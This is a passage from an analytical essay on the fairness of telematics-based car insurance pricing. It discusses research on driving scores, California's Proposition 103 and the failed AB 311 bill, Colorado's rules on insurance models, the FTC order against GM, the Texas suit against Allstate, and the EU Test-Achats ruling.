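Monitoring programmes can attract either safer or riskier drivers. Jin and Vasserman attributed 64% of the difference in risk between monitored and unmonitored drivers to changed driving, which leaves about a third for safer drivers being more likely to join. In the programme that Soleymanian and colleagues studied, the insurer had classed the drivers who joined as riskier than average. Boucher and Pigeon found the same in Canada, where Ontario's high premiums push risky drivers to seek any discount.

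The most striking result depends heavily on which drivers chose to enrol. Imke Reimers and Benjamin Shiller found that when telematics programmes arrived, 9% of drivers enrolled early and fatal accidents fell by 4.61%. If those drivers were as likely as anyone else to be in a fatal accident, they must have cut their own rate by 51%. Ben-Shahar accepts that they weren't typical and argues that the true figure is higher, because safe drivers are keener to join. But if the early joiners had twice the average risk, they would have accounted for 18% of fatal accidents, and the same fall would mean that they had cut their rate by about 26%, which would still save many lives.

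A regulator could avoid much of this guesswork by asking an insurer to invite a random sample of its customers to join, then compare the claims of everyone it invited, including those who declined, with the claims of its other customers.

### Several surcharges from one job

Drivers who can't change one behaviour often can't change the others. For example, a hospital cleaner might work nights and live 25 miles away because rents near the hospital are high. Her job adds to her mileage, night driving, time on busy roads and probably hard stops. Insurers usually multiply such factors, so surcharges of 20%, 25%, 15% and 20% would more than double her premium, although each looks modest.

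Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest that people in low-paid jobs may pay more under telematics because they work more nights and drive tired. They also give the opposite example of a law firm partner who drives badly after working too many hours. They offer no data on which effect is larger. An insurer rarely knows its customers' incomes, but it can compare premiums by neighbourhood before and after it introduces a driving score.

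Richer people can more easily afford to refuse monitoring, and this inequality doesn't depend on how anybody drives. A 12% discount is worth $120 to somebody with a $1,000 premium and $420 to a young driver with a $3,500 one. The young driver therefore pays $300 more for the same privacy, and usually has less money.

Supporters reply that driving data lets insurers stop using traits that are harder on the poor. Boucher and Pigeon tested this claim in a case study for a Casualty Actuarial Society series on race and insurance pricing. They modelled how often drivers claim and how much the claims cost, then measured how much five sensitive traits still affected the predictions after adding distance, braking, acceleration, turning and time of driving.

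The success was age, which had been one of the main factors in the artificial data and lost nearly all its influence. Marital status and sex lost theirs too, but neither had mattered much, so an insurer could have dropped them anyway. Credit score and territory both held up in the insurer's real records, and credit score kept some influence even in the artificial data. Credit score partly predicts whether people file a claim, which no record of their driving would show.

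The result for age has two possible explanations. Young people may pay more because many of them drive badly, in which case braking and distance measure the real cause and a careful nineteen-year-old gets a fair price. Or the driving record may only reveal who is young, because young people drive on different days and at different hours, and the insurer is still charging for age indirectly. Boucher and Pigeon's method can't separate these explanations. A regulator could ask for the same test using only measures with a plausible causal link to crashes, leaving out the days of the week.

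They also had no information on race or ethnicity, so they couldn't test the concern that prompted the series. And the driving data replaced more of the sensitive traits in a complex machine-learning model than in the simpler formulas that insurers can explain to customers, so an insurer may have to choose between a price that relies less on personal traits and a price it can justify to the customer.

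### People who pay the same should cost the same

Baumann and Loi (2023), in *Fairness and Risk*, defend a test for this kind of hidden burden that doesn't require anybody to know an individual's true risk. They ask whether drivers who pay the same premium have the same expected claims, whichever social group they belong to:

E(Y | D = d, A = 0) = E(Y | D = d, A = 1)

Y is a driver's claims cost for the year, D is the premium, d is any particular premium, and A marks which of two groups the driver is in. The test is usually called sufficiency. In their example, men and women both pay a premium of $800, but the men's expected claims are twice the women's, so the men get twice as much cover for their money.

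The test works for groups that no law protects, such as shift workers. Suppose an average claim costs $10,000 and the insurer has two prices:

| Premium | Group | Drivers | Claims in a year | Average claims cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $800 | Shift workers | 500 | 40 | $800 |
| $800 | Everybody else | 4,500 | 360 | $800 |
| $1,200 | Shift workers | 500 | 40 | $800 |
| $1,200 | Everybody else | 1,500 | 200 | $1,333 |

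Overall, each price exactly matches the claims of the drivers charged it. Among drivers charged $800, shift workers cost as much as anyone else. Shift workers charged $1,200 cost $400 less than they pay, because the night surcharge groups them with people who drive at night for other reasons. Ruth's class has the same problem in the invented example where tailgaters cost $1,600 and city commuters cost $800 but both pay the same price.

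Chance will always produce some gap. One as large as the gap in the $1,200 rows would arise by chance about once in 700 times, so the insurer would need to explain it. With a tenth as many drivers, it would arise about one time in three, and the test would be inconclusive. Baumann and Loi warn that finding no significant gap doesn't show that there is none. The need for enough drivers limits how narrowly a regulator can define the groups. Baumann and Loi leave the choice of groups to society's moral concerns.

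They rejected two alternative tests. One requires equal average premiums for all groups, which ignores real differences in risk. The other requires equal average premiums across groups only among people whose claims turned out the same. That sorts drivers by luck, and insurance exists to spread the cost of bad luck.

Baumann and Loi argue against equal average premiums on the assumption that insurance is private and people are free to refuse it. Car insurance is compulsory, so a legislature can't simply adopt their conclusion. They also accept that some people aren't responsible for their high risk and might deserve help from others, but they leave such subsidies out of their argument.

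A regulator should therefore know that adopting the test means accepting charging by risk, because a pooled price fails it wherever one group costs more to insure than another. Passing the test also doesn't depend on whether drivers can control what they are charged for. If night-shift workers really did cost $1,200 each to insure, the insurer could charge them $1,200 and pass, however little choice they had about their hours.

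### What people find unfair

Control matters to the public, judging by a Dutch online survey of 999 adults reported in *Discrimination and AI in insurance* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues, 2025). Respondents read one-sentence descriptions of pricing practices and rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that each practice was fair, that the customer could influence the premium, and that the basis for the premium was logical. A score of 3 is neutral.

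| What the premium depends on | Fair | Customer can influence it | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, recorded by a tracker | 3.30 | 3.69 | 3.22 |
| Price of the car | 3.17 | 3.29 | 3.27 |
| Age | 2.76 | 2.35 | 2.98 |
| Postcode | 2.14 | 2.16 | 2.26 |
| Daily steps (life insurance) | 2.07 | 2.81 | 2.06 |
| Gender | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.77 |
| A letter in the house number | 1.55 | 1.76 | 1.49 |

Dutch respondents rated the tracker best, but only a little above neutral. People who thought customers had more influence also tended to find the practices fairer. Ratings of how logical the practices were accounted for 84% of the variation in fairness ratings, compared with 54% for ratings of influence. Drivers would probably object to paying more for driving on Tuesdays, even if they could avoid it.

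People rated a discount for walking 10,000 steps a day about as unfair as pricing by postcode, even though walking is a behaviour. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues suggest that people may have thought of sore legs or busy days. Drivers who picture a crowded commute might also find a charge for hard braking unfair, but the survey covered the tracker as a whole, not braking, night driving or mileage separately.

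People also objected when poorer customers paid more, even as a side effect. They read about burglary insurance that cost more in neighbourhoods with more burglaries, and were told that poorer people would pay more on average as a result. They rated its fairness at 1.78.

The sample came from a commercial panel and wasn't fully representative of the Dutch population. People may also call a practice unfair and then buy the policy because it is cheaper. The researchers don't think governments should ban a practice just because a survey shows people dislike it, and a driver who resents paying for speeding may be wrong.

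The questions grew out of four signs of unfair pricing that van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius had proposed. They don't claim that any of the four always makes a price unfair, or that the list is complete. For telematics they found little danger under the first two, left the third open and saw some danger under the fourth:

- The customer has no influence on the premium. Drivers do control their phone use and speed, but a nurse has much less say over her hours, or a resident over the nearest junction.
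- The insurer uses a trait that seems irrelevant to the customer. They expect most drivers to see the connection between their driving and their claims. Drivers will see it for speed, but perhaps not for hard braking, and hardly for the day of the week.
- The price reinforces financial inequality. Telematics might do so through night work, or might do the reverse.
- The price excludes people from insurance. Monitoring lets some young drivers afford a policy for the first time, but it could also price the riskiest drivers out of the market.

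The first two verdicts are so favourable because Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius judge behaviour-based insurance as a whole. Those verdicts would be right for a programme that charges only for speeding and phone use, but not for one that adds night driving, location and hard braking without context, even if both companies advertised a price based on how the customer drives.

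## Applying the law in California

California is the only American state that keeps driving scores out of car insurance prices. An insurer there can't charge Ruth more for braking hard, or a nurse more for driving home at three in the morning. It must base prices first on the driver's official record, then on mileage and experience. In 2026 legislators considered a bill that would have let insurers use a driving score in place of the official record. The bill failed, but both sides had to apply the arguments about premiums like Ruth's to the wording of a law.

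### What voters decided in 1988

California's voters passed Proposition 103 in November 1988, when insurance prices were rising. Under section 1861.02 of the Insurance Code, which FindLaw publishes, insurers must set car premiums from three factors, in decreasing order of importance:

1. the driver's safety record
2. the number of miles he or she drives in a year
3. the number of years of driving experience.

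The Insurance Commissioner, an elected official, can allow other factors, such as the type of car, if they have "a substantial relationship to the risk of loss". Using a factor without that approval is unfair discrimination, however well the factor predicts claims. Insurers also need the commissioner's approval before charging new rates, and the public can read their filings.

The proposition doesn't define "driving safety record". Since 1989 the state's regulations have treated it as the record at the Department of Motor Vehicles, which lists traffic convictions and crashes for which the driver was mainly at fault. Insurers look back three years.

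Drivers with a good official record also get the Good Driver Discount. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group whose founder, Harvey Rosenfield, wrote the proposition, lists the requirements in *Automobile Rates & Good Driver Discount Plan*. A driver must have held a licence for three years, have no more than one violation point in that time, and not have been mainly at fault in a crash that hurt somebody. A crash that only damaged property counts as one point, so a driver who caused one can still qualify. Some serious convictions rule a driver out for more than three years.

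Insurers can't refuse to sell a good driver a policy, and they must charge that driver at least 20% less than the same driver would otherwise pay. They owe this discount even if good drivers' claims aren't 20% lower. The discount saves good drivers much less than 20% of the average price if most customers qualify. Suppose four in five customers qualify and the insurer needs $1,000 a driver on average. With a 20% discount, it has to charge good drivers $952 and the others $1,190, so good drivers save only $48 compared with charging everyone the same price.

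### Other drivers' claims in the California price

California's law comes closer than most to pricing drivers on their own records, but it specifies only which facts about a driver count and in what order. Insurers still use other people's claims to work out how much each fact should affect the premium. For example, a driver with two tickets pays more because other drivers with two tickets have had higher claims costs. Under Section 2632.7 of the California Code of Regulations, insurers analyse the factors one at a time, in the legal order, and measure how much of the variation in claims costs each one explains after the earlier ones.

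Insurers then have to check that the order comes out right. California Code of Regulations' *Section 2632.8* defines the weight of a factor as

weight = Σ |Rᵢ − R| × Eᵢ × B

- Rᵢ is the multiplier for category i of the factor, such as drivers with one ticket.
- R is the average multiplier across all drivers, which is 1 for factors that multiply the price.
- Eᵢ is the share of insured driving time that falls in category i.
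- B is the base rate in dollars.

The weight is therefore the average number of dollars by which a factor moves a premium up or down. The insurer calculates it over all the cars it insures, or over another large set of data that the regulation allows. Here is an invented insurer with a base rate of $1,000:

| Factor | Multipliers | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Driving safety record | 0.90 for 80% of drivers, 1.40 for 20% | $160 |
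| Miles driven | 0.88 for half, 1.12 for half | $120 |
| Years of experience | 0.95 for 90%, 1.45 for 10% | $90 |
| Claim frequency in the driver's ZIP code | 0.80 for half, 1.20 for half | $200 |

The ZIP code has the largest weight, which the law doesn't allow. The insurer can raise the weights of the three mandatory factors or move the ZIP code multipliers closer to 1. If it only changes the multipliers, it has to multiply their distance from 1 by about 0.44, which makes them 0.91 and 1.09 and lowers the ZIP code's weight to $88. Drivers in the low-claim half then pay about $112 more than their ZIP code's claims would justify, and drivers in the other half pay about $112 less. California accepts this cross-subsidy so that address counts for less than driving.

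The ZIP code figures can even come from customers of rival companies. Many insurers have too few claims of their own to compare neighbourhoods, so the state publishes figures for them to use. The California Department of Insurance's *The 2008 California Private Passenger Auto Frequency and Severity Bands Manual* (2008) pooled the whole industry's data, including nearly 1.4 million claims for bodily injury. It estimated that a ZIP code needs 27,991 years of insured driving before its own rate of such claims is fully reliable. About a third of ZIP codes had so little data that their own record got at most half the weight, and the rest came from the surrounding territory. These ZIP codes were mostly rural and together had only 1.4% of the insured driving. A careful driver in one of them could pay a price based largely on crashes in neighbouring towns by people insured with other companies.

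### Devices that may count miles but nothing else

Insurers in California can use tracking devices for the second factor, miles driven. The state issued pay-as-you-drive rules in 2009 and approved the first programmes, from State Farm and the Automobile Club of Southern California, in December 2010 (Claims Journal, *California Approves Pay-As-You-Drive Insurance Programs*, 2010). An insurer can check mileage through its own odometer readings, readings by repair shops or emissions-testing stations, reports from the customer, or a device in the car (Insurance Journal, 2009). The rules bar insurers from collecting the car's location to set the premium.

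The August 2009 draft let insurers use a device only to collect information for "determining actual miles driven", according to comments on the draft by Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, an advocacy group. The group objected that customers would get no notice of what else a device recorded or how long the insurer kept it.

Outside California, State Farm's Drive Safe & Save programme measures braking, speed and phone use as well as miles driven. Its California programme had the same name but could charge only for miles, the measure best supported by the Belgian data.

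### How AB 311 would have turned a score into a record

Assemblymember Tina McKinnor first proposed allowing driving scores through Assembly Bill 1833. She pulled that bill from its first hearing and moved the text into AB 311, which began in 2025 as a housing bill to help tenants take in people at risk of homelessness. The Assembly had passed the housing version 77 to 0 but never voted on the driving-data version.

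The final text of the California Legislature's *Consumer Driving Data Protection Act of 2026* (2026) is dated 9 July 2026. Its central clause, section 1861.51, would have let a consumer choose telematics "to establish their driving record". Legislators can amend Proposition 103 only by a two-thirds vote, and only in ways that further its purposes. In 2005 a state appeals court also held that only the commissioner can add optional factors. To avoid these limits, the drafters left the list of factors alone and offered a second way of measuring the first factor, driving record.

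The driving safety record must carry the most weight, so a score that replaced it would have had to affect premiums more than mileage, experience or any other factor. The insurer could still have considered an enrolled driver's official record, but apparently only for violations worth two or three points. Enrolling could therefore have kept ordinary speeding tickets from raising a driver's premium.

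A good driver who enrolled would have kept the Good Driver Discount for the first policy term. After that, "continuation of the discount may be determined on telematics-based data". Suppose Ruth lives in California and pays $952, the good driver's price in the example above. If her insurer decided after one term that somebody who brakes as she does isn't a good driver, she would pay $1,190 even though she had no crashes or tickets.

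#### What insurers could record

Under section 1861.6, an insurer or its supplier could collect only the data strictly necessary to tell whether the driver was:

- keeping to the speed limit or the speed of the traffic
- braking abruptly "in a dangerous manner"
- coming to a complete stop at stop signs and red lights
- changing lanes frequently, as a sign of weaving through traffic.

Other clauses banned recording the time of driving, the car's location, sound or pictures of people inside or outside the car, and biometric data such as faces or heart rates. The July amendments added the ban on time and location, which would have protected night-shift workers from a surcharge for their hours. This ban put fairness ahead of accuracy, because night driving predicts claims.

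The list leaves out phone use, which is the easiest of the measured behaviours to give up. Yet the bill's findings describe it as a dangerous habit, and supporters promised that the bill would discourage it.

The rules would also have been hard to follow. One clause banned "precise geolocation data outside of a rated trip", which suggests that an insurer could record location during a trip, but other clauses banned location data outright. Without knowing where a car is, an insurer can't know the speed limit or whether there is a stop sign. Under the bill, insurers were to count only dangerous braking, but they would have had little information to distinguish Ruth's stops in city traffic from a tailgater's.

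#### Joining, checking and leaving

Insurers needed a driver's written consent, on a separate document, to enrol them. They couldn't require enrolment as a condition of cover or surcharge people who declined, and they needed the commissioner's approval to offer a discount for enrolling. They could normally raise premiums no more than once every six months.

Customers would have had unusually good chances to object. The insurer would have had to record their driving for at least 30 days and show them the data before using it. They could accept a price based on the data, have it deleted and try once more for at least another 30 days, or leave the programme. They could also appeal against wrong data or how the insurer used it. If the data came from a phone, the insurer had to resolve a request for correction in the customer's favour, which would have helped people whose app mistook a bus ride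 for a drive. Anyone who kept making fraudulent requests would again have been priced on the traditional factors.

An early draft let insurers use the data until the end of the policy term after a customer withdrew consent. The July text required collection to stop at once.

#### Approval by the commissioner, in private

Section 1861.55 required an insurer to file every data element, the scoring model with its variables and weights, its validation studies, its consent forms and the names of its suppliers. The commissioner could order independent audits and suspend a programme that made rates "excessive, inadequate, or unfairly discriminatory".

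The public would have seen much less. Proprietary information and trade secrets in the filing became confidential, and people suing an insurer couldn't obtain them either. The commissioner would have known how much each hard stop cost Ruth, but Ruth would have had to rely on the explanation her insurer owed her on request.

Insurers need to match driving data with claims to set their weights, but section 1861.6 of the bill required them to delete the data as soon as they had assigned a rating, and section 1861.61 barred them from combining it with any other data. They would probably have had to use weights from other states, so Ruth's charge for hard braking would have been based on accidents in, say, Ohio or Texas. The same rules would have made it difficult to produce the validation studies that the bill required, or to settle an appeal after the data had been deleted.

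### The case for the bill

Road-safety groups sponsored AB 311, and insurers' associations backed it. Damian Kevitt, founder of Streets Are For Everyone, told Capitol Weekly (*Driving data bill stalls…again*, 2026) that drivers would be "literally getting paid to drive safer". Other supporters pointed out that 49 states already allow such programmes.

Supporters of the bill accept that a price should depend on things people can change, and argue that daily driving is easier to change than a three-year record. They have some evidence for this, since Jin and Vasserman estimated that monitored drivers became 30% safer. Drivers can also mostly control the four behaviours on the bill's list, apart from hard stops caused by other people. But the safety argument would have been stronger if the list had included phone use.

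Supporters also borrowed from the own-record version by calling the score a driving record. They argue that the official record shows where the police were as well as how people drove. The bill's findings cite a 2022 study by William Cai and colleagues, which compared traffic stops with speeding measured by telematics in several American cities. Speeding had no correlation with a neighbourhood's racial make-up, but after adjusting for speeding, the study found that police stopped more people for it in neighbourhoods with more non-White residents. A ticket is therefore partly the result of other people's decisions, as being hit from behind is. Lisa Pinals, who co-wrote the study, also wrote one for Cambridge Telematics, a telematics company, so the sponsors' interests deserve some attention, but the point about tickets is sound.

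Whether drivers would have saved money is less clear. The Maryland Insurance Administration surveyed 18 insurers with about 81% of that state's market. *Bill that would have allowed insurers to track driving habits dies* (Darmiento, 2026) reports that in 2023 telematics lowered the price for 31.2% of enrolled drivers, raised it for 23.6% and made no difference to the rest. "Discount programme" is therefore a poor description, though the figures don't show whether the drivers who paid more were worse drivers.

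### The case against it

The Consumer Federation of America opposed AB 311, although it wants insurers to use telematics under strict rules and the bill's findings quoted its work. In its letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee, *Oppose AB 311* (2026), Douglas Heller and Michael DeLong wrote that people who had never caused a crash or had a ticket could lose their 20% discount after one term. Being a "good driver" would depend on a score instead of driving history, and each company would calculate that score differently.

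This is the own-record version of the objection, and Ruth's situation fits it exactly. It is a strong objection to this bill, because the Good Driver Discount promises drivers a lower price for what they have done, and the bill would have replaced that with a forecast. The letter omits how easily a driver could have left the programme. The bill didn't amend the clause that entitles good drivers to the discount, so Ruth could presumably have quit and had her $952 price back at renewal.

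Leaving might not have protected Ruth for long. If the gentle brakers all enrolled and only her class kept the traditional policy, an insurer that based each policy's price on the claims of the drivers who held it would charge her $1,200, even without a surcharge for declining. The commissioner could have refused such a rate, but the bill didn't clearly require a refusal.

Like the bill's supporters, a coalition of consumer and privacy groups, including Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and TechEquity Action, judged fairness by what drivers can control, but it reached the opposite conclusion. It argued that people who work nights don't choose when they commute, and that scores for braking and speed penalize driving in dense cities (letter reproduced in a Senate committee's analysis in CalMatters' *AB 311*, 2026). The July amendments addressed the first complaint but not the second. The coalition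 added that poorer drivers would find it harder to join a program, because they more often have older cars and no suitable phone, and the bill let insurers turn people away as technically incompatible.

The Department of Insurance, which the commissioner runs, objected that the June draft made an insurer responsible for a supplier's violations only if the insurer knew about them. The Department called this a "substantial liability loophole", because an insurer could avoid responsibility by not checking. The July text narrowed the loophole by adding violations that the insurer "reasonably should have known" about, but the Department still had no direct power over suppliers.

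The Department also argued that Proposition 103 requires verifiable government records. Section 1861.02 doesn't say so, and mileage reported by customers isn't a government record. Still, a state record has an advantage over a score because any insurer can look it up and find the same tickets, while one company's score may be useless to another.

Secrecy drew the widest opposition. Heller and DeLong objected that insurers could hide their pricing models, and that the bill did not require testing whether scores disadvantage racial minorities. Carmen Balber, executive director of Consumer Watchdog, told Capitol Weekly that Proposition 103 had made everything that goes into a rate public, and that legislators who wanted to end this should ask the voters. Balber also feared that data brokers could identify drivers from supposedly anonymous trip data. The privacy coalition cited a 2013 study of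 1.5 million people in which four records of where and when a person had been were enough to identify 95% of them.

These complaints about privacy and supervision are separate from the three versions of the objection, since they would apply equally to a perfectly accurate score based only on things drivers control. But secrecy weakens the supporters' argument, because drivers can't avoid a charge if they don't know what triggers it.

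Neither side relied on the argument that other people's accidents are no reason to charge a driver more. Opponents of pricing from driving data were defending Proposition 103, under which insurers use all drivers' claims to decide how much a ticket raises a driver's premium.

### How the bill ended

Two Senate committees approved AB 311 in June without a vote against it. On 13 August 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill, which ended its chances for the year. The committee gave no public reason. Senator Roger Niello, vice chair of the Senate Insurance Committee, thought the likely cause was the cost to the Department of Insurance, which expected to need 14 more staff. The department estimated the cost at $2.03 million in the first year, $3.90 million in the second and $3.62 million a year after that. The bill provided no money for this.

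The Department of General Services, which manages about 36,000 state vehicles, gave a larger cost estimate. It uses telematics to plan maintenance, check fuel use and monitor safety. One of the bill's privacy clauses barred government bodies from collecting any identifiable driving data, not just data from insurers. The department expected to spend tens of millions of dollars a year replacing its system with manual records. Legislators could remove this cost by limiting the clause to data from insurers.

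Insurers' lobbyists said they had been close to an agreement with the Department of Insurance, so the proposal may return. Much depends on the Insurance Commissioner elected in November 2026. During the campaign, candidate Jane Kim told Capitol Weekly, "I'm skeptical; I would love to see more information", and named data collection as the industry's biggest hurdle. The campaign of her opponent, Ben Allen, did not reply to the newspaper.

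A commissioner who favored telematics could propose hard braking as an optional factor without waiting for the legislature. It would have to weigh less than years of experience, which means less than $90 in the invented insurer's table. Multipliers of 1.20 for Ruth's class and 0.95 for the gentle brakers give a weight of $80, so the insurer could still charge her 20% more for braking hard. But the score couldn't take away her Good Driver Discount, which would still depend on her official record.

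## Applying the law in other US states, the European Union and the United Kingdom

Outside California, an insurer can generally charge Ruth more for braking hard. Other laws can still limit whose accidents the insurer counts or what it measures about the customer. Some make the insurer test or explain the price, and others govern only how it gets the driving data. The two best-known American cases about driving data, against General Motors and Allstate, concern only how companies got it, so Ruth's surcharge would remain even if the government won everything it asked for in both.

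### Why "unfairly discriminatory" doesn't help Ruth

Most American states forbid rates that are "excessive, inadequate, or unfairly discriminatory". The last two words have a technical meaning. Under *Standards for rates* in the Colorado Revised Statutes, unfair discrimination exists if, after allowing for practical limitations, price differences "fail to reflect equitably the differences in expected losses and expenses". Drivers in Ruth's class cost the insurer $250 a year more than gentle brakers, and she pays $250 more, so her insurer meets this standard.

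The pooled price is harder to defend under this wording, because people with different expected costs would all pay $1,000. The statute in effect turns actuarial fairness into law. It expressly allows insurers to group risks into classes and then adjust the class price for an individual. So an insurer may give Ruth credit for fifteen clean years, but the standard doesn't require it to.

Two phrases could still help a challenger. An insurer may use any difference among customers that it can show to have a "probable effect" on losses, and that would be hard to show for driving on Tuesdays. Insurers would resist reading this phrase to require proof of cause, because their actuaries' professional standard doesn't require it. The allowance for "practical limitations" could help city drivers who are grouped with tailgaters, because an insurer that already records the type of road can't call it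 impractical to separate the two groups.

The same statute also limits whose accidents count, which is rare. Insurers must base Colorado rates on losses in Colorado. If they have too few, they can add losses from states where claims are similarly frequent and expensive, and if those aren't enough, from the whole country. They must give Colorado's own losses as much weight as possible and record which states they used. If the rule applies to the weights in a driving score, as its wording suggests, a supplier that fitted one formula to drivers in forty states would have to justify using it on Omar. His price would still depend on other people's crashes, but mostly on those of people who drive on the same roads in the same weather.

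### Colorado's test for algorithms

In 2021 Colorado added a second meaning of unfair discrimination for insurers that use outside data or predictive models. Under Colorado Revised Statutes' *Insurers’ use of external consumer data and information sources*, an insurer's use of a model is illegal if the model correlates with a listed trait such as race, sex, religion or disability, its use has a disproportionately negative result for that group, and that result "exceeds the reasonable correlation" to the insurer's costs.

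The last condition matters most for a driving score. Suppose a score adds an average of $90 to the premiums of one ethnic group compared with everybody else. If that group's claims also cost $90 more per driver, the insurer is probably within the law. If they cost only $30 more, the insurer has to explain the other $60. The statute sets no threshold for how large an unexplained gap must be, or for how sure a regulator must be that it isn't due to chance.

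This test resembles Baumann and Loi's, which compares the claims of people who pay the same premium, but it protects only the groups that the statute lists. An insurer could charge night-shift workers more than they cost to insure without breaching the statute.

#### What car insurers have to do

The first rules under the law covered life insurance. Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended them to car and health insurers from 15 October 2025 and named telematics among the outside data it covers. A car insurer that uses driving scores must now:

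- put its board, or a committee of the board, in charge of overseeing them
- keep an up-to-date inventory of its data sources and models, with version numbers and reasons for any material change
- check that the data are "credible, relevant, and appropriate" for their purpose
- monitor whether a model's performance drifts over time
- test for unfair discrimination by race, with methods that the Division sets
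- give customers the information they need to act on a decision that goes against them.

The insurer is responsible for all of this even if a supplier built the score, so Colorado's rule has no loophole like the one in the June draft of AB 311.

The inventory would show what changed when somebody last refitted a driving score, which is one of the harder things to find out about it. The information for customers could help Ruth directly, because insurers will have to explain significant rate increases, according to Actuarial Review, the magazine of the Casualty Actuarial Society. If the insurer told her that hard braking had added $200, she would at least know what to work on.

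The test for race, the part that bears on fairness between groups, doesn't exist yet for car insurance. The Division drafted testing rules for life insurers in September 2023 and hadn't updated the draft two years later, according to the law firm Debevoise's client note *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025). On 10 June 2026, three weeks before car insurers' first annual reports were due, the Division reissued a bulletin excusing them from describing any tests until it adopts the rules. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* points out that every other requirement still applies.

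Testing will be difficult because the statute doesn't require insurers to ask customers their race, so they will probably have to estimate it from things like names and addresses. The public may see little of the results. Whatever insurers give the Division under this law is confidential, even from people suing them, although the commissioner may publish combined figures.

### General Motors and the meaning of consent

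General Motors (GM) sells cars whose OnStar service can record how people drive. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that GM used a misleading enrolment process for OnStar and a feature called Smart Driver, then sold the driving records. Some buyers were consumer reporting agencies, which compile files on individuals for insurers and lenders. GM settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the Commission issued its final order in January 2026.

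The FTC's *Decision and Order* on GM covers the kinds of data insurers use to set prices: hard braking, hard acceleration, hard cornering, crossing a high-speed threshold, late-night driving and seat-belt use, as well as precise location. GM may not give any of these data to a consumer reporting agency for five years. For twenty years it must also get drivers' express consent before collecting, using or sharing them, with exceptions such as emergencies and repairs.

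For consent to count under the order, GM must tell the driver what data it will collect, why, and who will receive it, in a notice separate from the privacy policy. Each unrelated service needs its own consent, so a driver who agrees to roadside help hasn't agreed to an insurance score. GM can't make the car work worse for drivers who refuse, except for features that technically need the data. It must also delete most of the data it collected earlier unless the driver now agrees to let GM keep it.

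The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, which represents insurers, asked the FTC to drop the five-year ban, arguing that it would hurt consumers, limit competition in telematics insurance and burden smaller companies. The FTC (2026) replied that GM drivers could still send data straight to their insurers through phone apps or plug-in devices. This answers the concern about drivers well, but it is less convincing for small insurers, which may have wanted to buy ready-made data because they have too few customers to cover the cost of their own apps.

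The order binds only GM, and it doesn't limit what an insurer may charge for a hard stop once the driver has agreed to share that data. It protects the customer being priced much better than the customers whose crashes are used to set the weights. Its definition of covered data excludes records that GM can no longer link to a person or vehicle. An insurer couldn't match such records with claims, but a supplier that detects crashes from sensors, like the one Cevolini and Esposito described, might not need names. Data from thousands of drivers could then be used to help set the price of Ruth's braking without their knowledge.

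### Texas against Allstate and Arity

Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, sued Allstate and its data subsidiary Arity on 13 January 2025. According to Hunton's *Texas AG Sues Allstate for Violations of Texas Privacy Law*, the state alleges that Arity paid developers to build tracking software into phone apps such as GasBuddy, which people use to find cheap petrol. The software allegedly sent Allstate trillions of miles of location data, which Allstate allegedly used to justify higher rates. The state also relies on its laws on data brokers and unfair insurance practices, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that welcomed the suit.

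So far the court dispute has been about where Texas may sue. On 10 April 2025 a trial judge ruled that Texas courts had no jurisdiction over Allstate Corporation, the parent company, or Arity 875, one of its data companies (Bloomberg Law, *Allstate Ends Texas Data Collection Claims in Latest Paxton Blow*, 2025). An appeals court heard Texas's case against Arity 875 on 21 May 2026, and the judges seemed divided. The company's lawyer argued that Texas should have sued in Illinois (Bloomberg Law, *Allstate Defense to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court*, 2026).

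If the allegations are true, drivers had no chance to avoid a higher price, because they didn't know that an app for finding petrol was rating them. This is a clear example of the control version of the objection. Texas's remedy would be consent, but consent doesn't make a price fair. A driver who agreed to everything could still pay $400 a year towards the tailgaters' claims, and a price could match a driver's risk exactly without his consent.

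### Test-Achats: why the EU banned pricing by sex

The European Union has gone further than Colorado by forbidding insurers to charge men and women different premiums, however good the statistics are. In 2004 its member governments adopted a directive, a law that each country must put into effect, requiring equal premiums for men and women on new contracts from December 2007. Article 5(2) let countries keep proportionate differences where sex was "a determining factor" in the risk and accurate data supported the difference. Belgium used this option for life insurance. The consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged the Belgian law, and the country's constitutional court referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

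On 1 March 2011, in *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres*, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down Article 5(2) with effect from 21 December 2012. The Council, which represents the governments, had defended the option with an argument that Ruth's insurer could also make. Equal treatment means treating comparable situations alike. The Council argued that if statistics show that men and women present different risks, their situations may not be comparable, so charging them differently isn't discrimination.

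The judges didn't dispute the statistics. They replied that whether two situations are comparable depends on the purpose of the law in question:

1. The directive's purpose in insurance was the same premium for both sexes, and its preamble called any departure an "exemption".
2. The directive therefore already treated men and women as comparable.
3. Governments could phase in equal premiums gradually, but Article 5(2) set no end date, so the exemption might last for ever.
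4. An endless exemption worked against the directive's own purpose, and it conflicted with the ban on sex discrimination in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

This reasoning doesn't establish that charging one person based on other people's accidents is wrong. Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General who advised the judges, acknowledged in her *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott* (2010) that the Council could in principle have left insurance out of the directive. The ban therefore rests on a legislative choice, as the women's victory in *Manhart* did. No EU law treats gentle and hard brakers as comparable, so Ruth would lose at the second step.

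The judgment doesn't adopt Kokott's argument about control, so that version of the objection lacks the backing of the EU's highest court. Rego (2014), in *Statistics as a basis for discrimination in the insurance business*, sees the ruling as a sharp turn away from the idea that insurers may use any factor their statistics support. She criticises the court for not saying which other factors remain acceptable. A regulator can't tell from the judgment whether using age or night driving could also be prohibited.

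### When another factor stands in for sex

Guidelines from the European Commission (2011) on applying the ruling let insurers keep using factors correlated with sex, provided they are "true risk factors in their own right". Engine size is an obvious candidate, because men tend to drive more powerful cars, but those cars cost more to insure whoever drives them.

A rating factor can affect claims costs in its own right and still pick up part of the effect of a banned factor, such as sex. In an invented example, an insurer has 1,000 customers. Men cost it €100 more a year than women, and a powerful car adds €100 a year for either sex.

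| Car | Men | Women | Cost of a man | Cost of a woman | Price if the insurer just drops sex | Price without the stand-in effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
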